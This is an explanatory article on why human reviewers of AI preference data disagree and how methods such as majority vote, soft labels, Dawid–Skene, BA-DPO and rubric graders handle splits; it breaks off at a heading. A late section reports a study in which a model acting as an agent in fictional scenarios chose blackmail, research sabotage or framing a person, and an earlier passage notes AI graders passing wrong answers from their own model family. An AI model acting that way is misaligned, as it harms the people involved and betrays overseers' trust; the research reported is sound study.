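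Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. They had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, try to predict each expert's scores. Without any training on the experts, the model matched one person's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%. Such different results would be unlikely if the experts had all used the scale in the same way.

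### Unclear requests and differences of style

People disagree about ordinary chatbot answers too, not just those about suicide or research strategy. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Leaving out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference, they found that people favoured different answers in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

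Zhang and colleagues then read samples of these pairs and identified likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals with different wording | 20% | 0% |

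In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer has 356 words and the other has 53. If the guidelines don't mention length, a reviewer could prefer either answer without making a mistake. An editor team could remove much of this disagreement with a house style, though it would then be training the model on the company's taste.

A house style won't help when the user's request is unclear. Another user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server," a type of database software. One answer described the server in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt, and only the user knows which they wanted.

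Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than reviewers' errors. Their evidence is reasonable but indirect, because they inferred the causes from the texts. When three of them classified the same examples, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6. If two reviewers overlook a false claim in the longer answer and two others notice it, the split could easily look like a disagreement about length.

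The form that reviewers fill in also affects which answers they disagree about. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers, scoring each answer separately in one task and choosing between the two in the other. The instructions were deliberately vague about what "quality" meant. Agreement on the winner was about the same in both tasks, with kappas of 0.38 and 0.40. But the pairs that caused serious disagreement mostly differed between the tasks, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

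More surprisingly, individual students were inconsistent between the scoring and choosing tasks. A student's choice matched the preference implied by their own scores 60% of the time, about as often as two different students' choices matched each other (59%). Many of the mismatches involved a tie, however, and students reversed their own preference in only about 12% of cases. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two tasks may measure somewhat different things.

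### Different values and missing expertise

Interviews with the psychiatrists show how people with similar training can have different priorities. A always asked first, "could this hurt someone?" B worried that a safe answer could be so cold that the person would close the chat and never try again. C put most weight on cultural context, because an answer that suits one community may be quite wrong for another. All three understood the scale and could defend their approach to a colleague.

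Disagreements that come from differences in knowledge can look the same in the scores as disagreements with other causes. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions, and an AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on future AI systems. In 21%, they put different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty. In 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. Misreading accounted for 17%, confusing text for 6%, and uncertainty about whether a proposal answered its prompt for 5%. The rest had other causes.

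A team could resolve roughly a third of these disagreements with clearer text, a second reading or a reference to the missing paper. It could not resolve a disagreement about how future AI systems will behave, because nobody yet knows the right answer.

A supervisor can distinguish a gap in knowledge from a difference in values by supplying the missing information and seeing whether the reviewer changes their mind. In one recorded discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal because it was a simple first step. Their partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal, citing research that supported it. By the end, both understood the other's reasons but kept their original rankings, so they seem to have differed in priorities.

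Asking experts to write down their criteria doesn't always help. Lin and colleagues gave their model each expert's background, then added the expert's own account of how they assigned scores. Adding the account made the model's predictions less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. The experts wrote their accounts after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. The model was also small and may have been bad at using the accounts. Still, a team that writes guidelines by interviewing its best editors should check that the editors' past decisions follow the rules they describe.

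### Inattention

Reviewers can't judge text they haven't read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked what 300 online workers read as they compared pairs of answers. Their software blurred the text except under the mouse pointer. Each worker judged ten of the 1,000 pairs, and three workers judged each pair.

Workers often skipped the later parts of answers, even though answers averaged only about 140 words. An answer with a false claim in its last sentence may therefore score higher than one with the same claim in its first. Teams that plant errors in test items should put some near the end of the answer.

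In 54% of trials, workers reread something, most often the answer they ended up choosing. Those who reread tended to agree more with other people, while longer reading times went with less agreement. A pair of answers with no obvious winner probably takes longer to read and also divides people, so this link doesn't show that slow reading causes disagreement. A supervisor therefore shouldn't treat speed alone as a sign of poor work.

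Attention can also change during a shift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions alter a reviewer's state and systematically distort their labels. If everyone is tired by late afternoon and starts preferring shorter answers, comparing their judgments won't reveal the problem. A team can check for this by giving the same items to different people at different times of day.

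### Opinions formed on the spot

Some judgments are unstable because the reviewer had no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people answered the same political questions months apart. On some issues, the answers were so inconsistent that many people seemed to be answering at random. Other research has found that people form opinions from whatever the question brings to mind. They may respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate, although the two mean the same thing.

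Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in existing AI data in the final version of their paper, now titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, some people scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model both an 87 and a 54. That person may have seen the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other.

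The researchers classified 44 cases in which repeated scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them and had formed one on the spot in 14. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't imply that most ratings are meaningless. The classification also requires guessing people's motives, since someone who moves a slider carelessly will produce the same scores as someone with no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

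Wording affects ratings even for serious requests. In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about how harmful prompts are, one person rated a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls as 100 and a differently worded version as 0. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent people from PluriHarms, the majority view on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent people also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so this difference may not mean that careful people see more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent people would produce a better reward model.

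### Repeating items with the same person

A team can separate noise from stable differences between reviewers by showing each reviewer some of the same items again a few weeks later. It should mix the repeated items into ordinary work and swap the order of the two answers. Unlike a test item, a repeated item needs no known answer, so this method also works for questions about balance.

If two editors share the same views and differ only through random slips, they should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier choices. If they are much more consistent with themselves than with each other, their views differ. Let a be the editors' agreement with each other, s the rate at which each repeats their own choice, and d the share of pairs on which their settled views are opposed. On pairs where they share a view, they agree at rate s. On the others, they agree only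 when exactly one of them slips, which happens at rate 1 − s. This gives:

$$a = (1-d)s + d(1-s), \qquad d = \frac{s-a}{2s-1}$$

The editors in the earlier example agreed on 76 of 100 pairs. If each repeats their own choice 76% of the time, their settled views are the same on every pair (d = 0) and noise explains all their disagreement. If each repeats it 85% of the time, their settled views differ on about 13 pairs, and at 95% they differ on about 21. These figures assume that the editors are equally consistent and equally likely to slip on every pair, though in practice people slip more on close calls.

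Each cause of disagreement tends to leave a different pattern.

| Cause | Will the reviewer usually repeat the judgment? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Yes, if they have settled on one reading | Rewrite the rule |
| Style | Yes | Choose a house style or accept both answers |
| Values | Yes | Decide whose values should count |
| Missing expertise | Yes if they hold a false belief, no if they are guessing | Consult a specialist |
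| Inattention | No | Shorten the task or the shift |
| Opinion formed on the spot | Often not, especially if the wording changes | Allow "no preference" |

Experts can also disagree with their own earlier scores. When Lin and colleagues asked their business experts to rescore some proposals after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores were the same. Another 37.5% were one point higher, and 25% were one point lower. All three percentages are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight scores. A one-point change on a subjective scale is a mild inconsistency, and some of the experts may have learned something in the meantime.

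The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study scored each answer only once, which weakens the claim that they disagreed on principle. The claim is still convincing for boundaries, because a rater would hardly give the same score to 332 of 360 answers by accident. For suicide and self-harm, some of the disagreement could be noise.

Repeat tests can make reviewers look more consistent than they are, because a reviewer who remembers an item may repeat the earlier choice without thinking. A reviewer who misreads a rule the same way each time can pass every test, so a supervisor also has to ask reviewers to explain their judgments.

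### How many reviewers each item needs

Many AI datasets contain one to five judgments per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) tested whether that is enough. They built a simulator from real datasets of subjective judgments, including 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people rated for toxicity. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and measured how reliably each design could show that one AI model was better than another.

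One, three or five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results that reflected the range of opinion often required more than ten. Adding items was usually better for comparing a model with the majority's view, while adding raters was better for capturing the range of opinion. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 judgments in total could be enough.

Small groups of reviewers can hide disagreement. Suppose the public splits 60–40 between two answers. Three randomly chosen reviewers will be unanimous 28% of the time, making a divisive question look settled, and their majority will favour the less popular answer 35% of the time. With eleven reviewers, unanimity almost never happens, but the majority still favours the less popular answer about a quarter of the time. If the public splits 90–10, three reviewers get the majority view right more than 97% of the time,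 and a team would do better to spend its money on more items than on more reviewers per item.

Korn and Welty studied data for testing models rather than training them, and few editor teams could have every answer read ten times. But a team of twelve could all read the same 80 answers, making 960 judgments. These would show which kinds of question the members disagree on, and the team could then use one or two readers for the kinds on which they nearly always agree. The team would have to repeat this when the model changed, because agreement about one model's answers may not carry over to another's. Jafari and colleagues found that the psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries was greatest for answers from GPT-5.

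For numerical scores, a standard formula predicts how reliable the average of k reviewers' scores will be:

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1) \cdot \text{ICC}}$$

Across all eight factors, the psychiatrists' ICC was 0.269, and averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to 0.525. Reaching 0.75 would take nine psychiatrists, or 32 for boundaries alone, assuming the others resembled the first three. Their average would be stable, but it could fall between A's standard and C's without matching either.

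## Turning split judgments into a trained model

Suppose nine editors compare the two invented answers about a $15 minimum wage. Six prefer the weighted answer, which is mostly about research. Three prefer the even answer because they think fairness means giving each side the same space. All nine judged carefully and would choose the same way next month. The developers have to turn these votes into training data, which may not reflect the three editors' view.

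### Majority vote

A majority vote turns the nine judgments into one preference pair that prefers the weighted answer, the same pair a 9–0 vote would produce. The loss on this pair keeps falling as the reward model scores the weighted answer further above the even one, so only the other training data and the limits built into training stop the model from scoring the even answer very low.

Majority voting works well when there is a right answer and reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If each of nine reviewers is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 98% of the time. It works badly when people disagree about values. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined models trained on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that people labelled for hate speech and offensive language. On posts that divided the labellers, about 70% of the models' predictions matched the majority's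 label and 30% matched a label chosen by anyone in the minority.

### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the proportions. Let d be the weighted answer's score minus the even answer's, and let σ(d) be the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for that gap. The loss becomes:

$$L = -\tfrac{2}{3}\ln \sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{3}\ln \sigma(-d)$$

For a 6–3 split, the loss is lowest when σ(d) is 2/3, so d is ln 2, or about 0.69. For an 8–1 split, d would be ln 8, or about 2.08. Entering the nine votes as nine separate pairs has the same effect.

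Nine votes are a small sample, though. If the editors were a random sample of a large pool, a 6–3 split is compatible with about 35% to 88% of the pool preferring the weighted answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach*, worried that one or two unusual raters could distort a soft label, and used patterns in the rest of the data to smooth it. People's average ratings of replies to someone in distress barely differed, at 2.60 out of 5 with majority labels, 2.57 with soft labels and 2.64 with smoothed labels.

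Other tests of soft labels had mixed results. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) trained models to find arguments with an unstated part. The model trained with soft labels found 71% of the implicit cases, compared with 61% for the model trained without them, but the two models also had different training objectives. On HateXplain, soft labels made no significant difference. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels had more effect on which comments the model and annotators agreed on than on how closely they agreed overall.

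A single score gap also can't show why people split. A gap of 0.69 could mean that people wavered between answers of nearly equal quality, or that two firm camps disagreed. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every individual vote, then checked whether a small score gap identified the pairs that had divided people. Guessing would give a 0.5 chance that a divisive pair had a smaller gap than one people agreed on, and the reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whichever labels they had learned from.

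Even a perfect soft label can vanish in the next step. Both RLHF and DPO use the constant β to keep the language model close to its starting point. If training ran to its optimum, the odds of producing one answer over the other would change by this factor:

$$e^{d/\beta}$$

When d is ln 2 and β is 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the factor is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A model that was initially equally likely to give either answer would give the even one about once in a thousand times after training. With β at 1, it would give the even answer a third of the time, matching the editors' split. A company may well prefer the first outcome, since a chatbot that switched between definitions of fairness at random would be strange. But engineers who want to preserve a minority view have to consider β as well as the labels.

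### Weighting editors by reliability

Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, estimates the right label for each item and each editor's reliability together:

1. Take the majority's label as the provisional right answer for every item.
2. Compare each editor's labels with those answers, and estimate how often the editor gives each label when each one is right.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
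4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

Developers who have some trusted labels can start from those instead. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started from 400 human labels when it combined the outputs of two AI classifiers.

Suppose all nine editors have an estimated accuracy of 80% and both labels were equally likely beforehand. Each vote multiplies the odds of the label it supports by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If six editors vote for the weighted answer and three vote against it, the odds that it is better are 4³, or 64 to 1, so the method gives a 98.5% probability that it is better. The probability is this high despite the 6–3 split because the method assumes that one label is right and that editors make independent mistakes.

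The method can also overrule the majority. If the three dissenters had an estimated accuracy of 95% and the other six only 60%, the odds would be about 600 to 1 in the dissenters' favour. A team needs this when three specialists recognise a fabricated quotation and six generalists don't. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the method on simulated annotators, using only items with a known right label, and found that it recovered that label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting.

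Questions about balance often have no single right answer. Suppose the same three of nine editors favour equal space on every contested question and lose each vote. Dawid–Skene will treat their principle as a high error rate. If their estimated accuracy falls to 30%, it will even count their votes as evidence for the opposite answer, so their objections make the result look more certain. The odds for the weighted answer are 64 to 1 when all nine editors are rated 80% accurate, and rise to about 52,000 to 1 when these three fall to 30%.

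*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) contrasts treating annotators as "noisy sensors of an objective truth" with treating the choice of a label as a kind of election. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that a related method, GLAD, estimates each item's difficulty as well as each annotator's ability. GLAD can therefore attribute some of a split to the item's difficulty, but it still assumes that the item has a right answer. A team would do better to use methods that assume a right answer only for factual labels, and to count votes about balance separately.

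### Predicting a spread of scores

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't in the reward model's input, such as an editor's definition of fairness. They prove that with hidden context, an ordinary reward model ranks answers by their average chance of beating the alternatives. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that ignores how much each voter cares.

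Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The low-income minority needs the information badly but is outvoted. No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record the strength of a preference. Voters under a Borda count can also gain by misreporting their preferences, so an editor who understood the system could exaggerate theirs to influence the result.

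Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version, each answer has a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, which is larger when people's scores are further apart:

$$P(\text{weighted preferred}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_w - \mu_e}{\sqrt{s_w^2 + s_e^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the subscripts stand for the weighted and even answers. A 6–3 split requires the fraction in brackets to be about 0.43. For example, the weighted answer might have a mean of 1.56 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and the even answer a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Other numbers fit the split just as well, so the model has to learn the standard deviations from patterns across many comparisons.

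Developers can use the spread to avoid answers that some people strongly dislike. They can train the language model on a low point in each answer's range of scores instead of the mean, such as the score that the answer has only a 1% chance of falling below. In this example, that score is about −1.23 for the weighted answer and −0.16 for the even one, so the even answer scores higher, although six of nine editors preferred the weighted one. Whether this is fair depends on the objection, because the same rule would also penalize a true statement that a minority strongly disliked.

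Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic data that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, without labeling them for the reward model. They then tested models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs, and the best cautious version did so in 13%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness judgments fell only from 68% to 66%.

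The method works less well on ordinary disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model of this type on MultiPref, it picked the preferred answer 53% of the time, compared with 66% for an ordinary reward model. Their own version, which also used ties and the strength of each preference, matched the ordinary model's 66%. It scored 0.62 at detecting divisive pairs, which is better than guessing, but it would still miss many of them.

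| Method | What it passes on from a 6–3 split | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One pair, the same as after a 9–0 vote | The minority disappears |
| Soft label | A score gap of about 0.69 | Wavering and firm disagreement look alike |
| Dawid–Skene | 98.5% certainty, if all nine have 80% accuracy | Principled dissent counts as error |
| Spread of scores | A mean and a range for each answer | Many different spreads fit the same votes |

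### Removing a declared bias

Editors can also agree for a bad reason. If most of them favour longer answers and the weighted answer is longer, the 6–3 result may partly be about length. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, extend DPO to allow for this. The developers first declare an attribute that software can detect, such as length. Each editor k then has a number θ_k for how strongly they favour it:

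$$P_k(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \theta_k(\delta_A - \delta_B)\big)$$

δ is 1 for an answer with the attribute and 0 for one without it. Training estimates the biases and the language model's weights together but keeps them separate, so a preference that θ explains doesn't have to become part of the model's behaviour.

Suppose the two answers have equal scores and an editor's θ for length is 1. The formula gives a 73% chance that this editor will choose the longer one. Choosing it pushes the model about half as hard as it would in ordinary DPO, while choosing the shorter one pushes nearly 50% harder.

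Suppose every editor's θ is 0.69. Length alone would then explain the whole 6–3 split, and the answers would be equally good. If every θ is instead 0, the weighted answer is better by 0.69. Both accounts fit the votes equally well. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, in general, votes can reveal how the editors' biases differ, but not how much bias they all share.

Someone therefore has to decide how common the attribute should be in the finished model's answers. By default, the method keeps it about as common as in the starting model, which preserves any existing bias, but developers can set a target instead. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision, like deciding what counts as bias, and write that the labels don't determine it. In the minimum wage example, a developer would subtract the six editors' idea of balance by declaring "gives one side more space" as the attribute,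 or the other three's by declaring "gives both sides equal space".

In one experiment, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to answers and simulated 60 annotators, most of whom favoured women's names. The starting models used a woman's name about half the time. After ordinary DPO they did so 96–97% of the time, and after BA-DPO 49–55%. BA-DPO's estimates of each annotator's bias closely matched the biases set in the simulation. But a version with a single bias parameter, θ, for all annotators reduced the language model's bias about as well, because the model receives no information about who made each judgment. The individual estimates are more useful for supervising a team, and Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating them as personal data.

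With real annotators from MultiPref, ordinary DPO lengthened a small model's answers by 96 tokens (words or parts of words), and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Removing all of it wouldn't necessarily be better, because longer answers are sometimes better. The method's main limitation is that it only removes biases someone has thought to declare.

### How small quirks grow

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues measured how five quirks affect reward models: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in one quirk, then compared the reward models' choices with people's. People slightly disliked the quirks on average, with a correlation of −0.12 between a quirk and their choices, compared with +0.36 for the reward models. The models' choices conflicted with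 the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

The training data contained some of the same leanings in milder form. When only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%. Yet on the test pairs for jargon, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time. People were about as unfavourable to flattery and vagueness in the training data as in the test, so the data can't easily explain why the models favoured vague answers. That preference may have come from pre-training.

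Training the language model can magnify a quirk again, even if the reward model has learned it accurately. A 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a score gap of about 0.18. With β at 0.1, under the formula given earlier, that gap multiplies the odds of the jargon version over the plain one by about six. The 65.5% preference for lists multiplies the odds of a list by about 600. Real training stops well short of the optimum the formula describes, and answers differ in many ways at once, but training still pushes the model in the same direction. A habit that affects only one choice in twenty is therefore still worth an editor team's attention.

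Bharadwaj and colleagues partly fixed the problem by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had extra jargon, padding or another quirk. The models' disagreements with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, and those about vagueness fell by almost 23 percentage points. But disagreements about lists and flattery rose by four or five points. The models had not favoured those quirks more than people did, so the new data overcorrected them. Editors can produce similar pairs by cutting a quirk from an answer.

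### Small datasets written by hand

A team can avoid some problems with votes by writing good answers. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) suggests that a small number of answers might be enough. Working at OpenAI, Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive topics, wrote a position on each, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80 questions with answers by a professional writer they hired. Ten of the questions targeted topics on which the model had done badly. The answer to a question about what makes a person beautiful explained that standards differ between people, cultures and generations.

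Human raters who didn't know which model had written each text found that the fine-tuned models' answers matched the intended positions significantly better. The answers also scored lower on an automated measure of toxicity. The largest models improved most. The largest fine-tuned model scored within one percentage point of the original on most tests of general ability. Fine-tuning on passages from books and Wikipedia also reduced toxicity, but by less, so good writing alone explains part of the reduction.

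The 80 answers also introduced new associations. The word the largest model most often linked with Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", and "Intelligence" became a common word for Jewish people. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that their positions came from an American point of view. GPT-3 had no other training of this kind, so 80 answers would probably change a current chatbot much less.

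*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project that took seven experts about a year and produced 2,782 written answers and 5,386 preference pairs in Arabic and English. The data is based on a framework of Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. The experts looked for questions that existing models answered badly, and wrote, edited or approved better answers. Their guidelines required them to acknowledge real scholarly disagreement without treating every position as equal. The dataset represents this framework rather than the opinions of Muslims in general.

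Sencar and colleagues added the data to the training of a small model with 4 billion weights. The experts' written answers made up about 0.1% of the fine-tuning data. Three senior experts then compared models on 150 new questions without knowing which was which. They preferred the model trained with the written answers in 51.3% of judgments and the one trained without them in 14.4%. The rest were ties or cases where both answers failed.

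Adding the preference pairs helped much less. The model trained on both kinds of data won 28.0% of judgments against the model trained on written answers alone, which won 20.9%, and the difference was not statistically significant. This may be because 91% of the pairs contained an expert-written answer and a model's answer to the same question, so they may have repeated what the model had already learned from the written answers.

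The main result should be treated with caution for two reasons. The three judges had helped develop the framework, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.142, although each of them favoured the new model overall. The new model's answers were also more than twice as long, averaging 340 words against 152, and longer answers tended to win. Some of that length was intentional, since the framework calls for context and explanation, but the test can't show whether the judges preferred the answers for their reasoning or their length.

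The project's reviewers also left out any answer on which they couldn't reach enough agreement. The 6–3 minimum wage item might never have entered a dataset built this way, and the finished model would have learned nothing from the experts about the questions that divided them most.

### Rubrics and AI graders

A team can apply its judgment to many more answers by writing a rubric, a list of specific criteria that an AI grader applies to each one. For the minimum wage question, a criterion might be "gives each view space in proportion to the evidence". With this criterion, the grader scores every answer by the six editors' view, and the other three editors' view has no effect. A rubric can therefore settle a split more completely than any of the voting methods. The team could instead write a separate set of criteria for each view and report both scores.

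Rubric grading is already common in medicine, where experts write the criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that the developers of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, refined their criteria to suit its AI grader. The wording has to be precise. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites evidence that small changes in wording can change a grader's verdict on the same behaviour.

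AI graders share some of the faults of reward models. They tend to favour longer answers, and the order of two answers can change which one they choose. According to the survey, they have also passed up to 50% of wrong answers from their own model family. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that fake references and elaborate formatting sway both AI graders and people. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, AI graders chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time and people about half the time.

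Some AI graders rate answers as wordy just because they are long. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI graders' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Averaging several graders doesn't remove a fault they all share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites research in which models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, so averaging helps less over time.

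AI graders also pick winners too readily when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI grader declared a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that had divided people, about the same as the 73.1% for pairs on which people agreed. A grader may also pick a winner for reasons the editors would reject. On another benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found six unclear requests where one model had asked the user to clarify, and the response that asked lost five times. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that AI labels matched human ones least on items where people disagreed most. The paper is more reassuring about demographic bias, since annotators' backgrounds mattered much less than how contentious the item was.

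Google published advice on auditing AI graders in October 2026. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises three checks: grading the same answer several times, comparing the grader with human experts using a chance-corrected measure of agreement such as kappa, and using several graders, each perhaps judging only one criterion. The second check catches lenient graders, because a grader that passes every answer has a kappa of zero however often it agrees with the experts.

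The first check is weaker evidence of quality. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a case in which two small graders gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's. An editor team should keep grading a random sample by hand, including some items its members disagree on, to see which side the AI grader's scores favor.

### From ethical advice to behaviour

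A model trained on editors' judgments will face situations the editors never considered. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested how far ethical training carries over to new situations. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it was working as an agent and could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of cases.

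Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios only reduced its rate of misbehaviour to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset did at least as well, even though it covered a different situation, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The model trained on this dataset also did best on a broader test of misbehaviour, which suggests it had learned more than how to pass the first test.

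Most of the improvement came from rewriting. Claude drafted each piece of advice, compared it with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave), and revised it. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% with the revision and 19% without it. This supports editing as a method, but the editor was an AI model. The experiment didn't test whether human editors' rewrites would work as well, or what would happen if the editors disagreed about the principles.

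An editor team can apply this by including the reasons for a judgment in the answer itself when they would help the user. A private note such as "too one-sided" helps a supervisor, but a model fine-tuned on the final text isn't trained on the note. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their scenarios cover a limited range of behaviour and that other companies' models may respond differently.

A model can also learn different values from the same examples, depending on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them identically. Models trained on different specifications could end up with different values. An editor team whose answers worked well in one model would therefore have to test them again in the next.

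## Hidden bias in reviewer teams

Editors who share a political outlook will agree about most political answers, so few of their cases will go to an adjudicator. They will also give the same verdicts when a supervisor repeats the items a month later. The supervisor can't use these rates of agreement and consistency to rule out a slant, because a fair and careful team would have similar ones.

### How voting strengthens a shared lean

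Suppose 70% of a large pool of reviewers sympathise with supporters of a higher minimum wage. They compare two answers of equal quality, one slightly kinder to supporters and one slightly kinder to opponents, and everyone picks the answer that favours their own side. If the team draws panels of three at random and follows the majority, the probability that the supporters' answer wins is:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

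The 70% of reviewers who share a lean decide 78% of the votes. Larger panels make this worse, because a shared lean doesn't cancel out the way unrelated mistakes do.

| Share of the pool with the lean | Two reviewers agree | Leaning side wins, panel of three | Leaning side wins, panel of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| 70% | 58% | 78% | 90% |
| 80% | 68% | 90% | 98% |
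| 90% | 82% | 97% | Over 99% |

Agreement rises as the team becomes more one-sided, even after correcting for chance. Kappa on these pairs is 0 for an evenly split team and 0.64 for a team that is 90% on one side. A manager who replaced the dissenters with like-minded people would see every reliability figure improve.

Keeping only unanimous verdicts skews the data even more. With a 70% lean, all three panel members favour the supporters' answer 34.3% of the time and the opponents' answer 2.7% of the time. If the team discards everything else as too contentious, about 93% of the remaining pairs will favour supporters.

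Entering each vote separately in the training data would at least stop the lean from growing. A reward model trained on the individual votes would learn a score gap of about 0.85 between the two kinds of answer, compared with about 1.29 if it were trained on the panels' majority verdicts.

These figures apply only to pairs of answers where a reviewer's lean decides which one they prefer. If one answer contains a fabricated statistic, most reviewers on both sides should reject it. A shared lean is harmful when the choice is close, as it often is with answers to contested questions.

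### Hiring and screening

A company can hire a one-sided team without asking about politics. Suppose applicants are split evenly between two sides and take a 20-item test with a pass mark of 15. Sixteen items are neutral, and every applicant has an 80% chance of getting each one right. On the other four, the "right" answer reflects the company's view of a contested question. Applicants who share that view also have an 80% chance on each of these, while the rest have a 30% chance.

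About 80% of the applicants who share the company's view will pass, compared with about 40% of the others. As a result of these four questions, two-thirds of the new team will share the company's view. InstructGPT's developers ran this risk on sensitive topics by favouring applicants whose labels matched their own.

Recruitment can narrow the pool of reviewers before anyone takes a test. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, note that InstructGPT's contractors were predominantly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated. Almost none were 65 or older. Widowed people and people who often attend religious services may also be hard to recruit through the usual vendors. On an unbalanced team, a forceful reviewer has fewer dissenters to persuade in a consensus meeting.

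### Apple's changed guidelines

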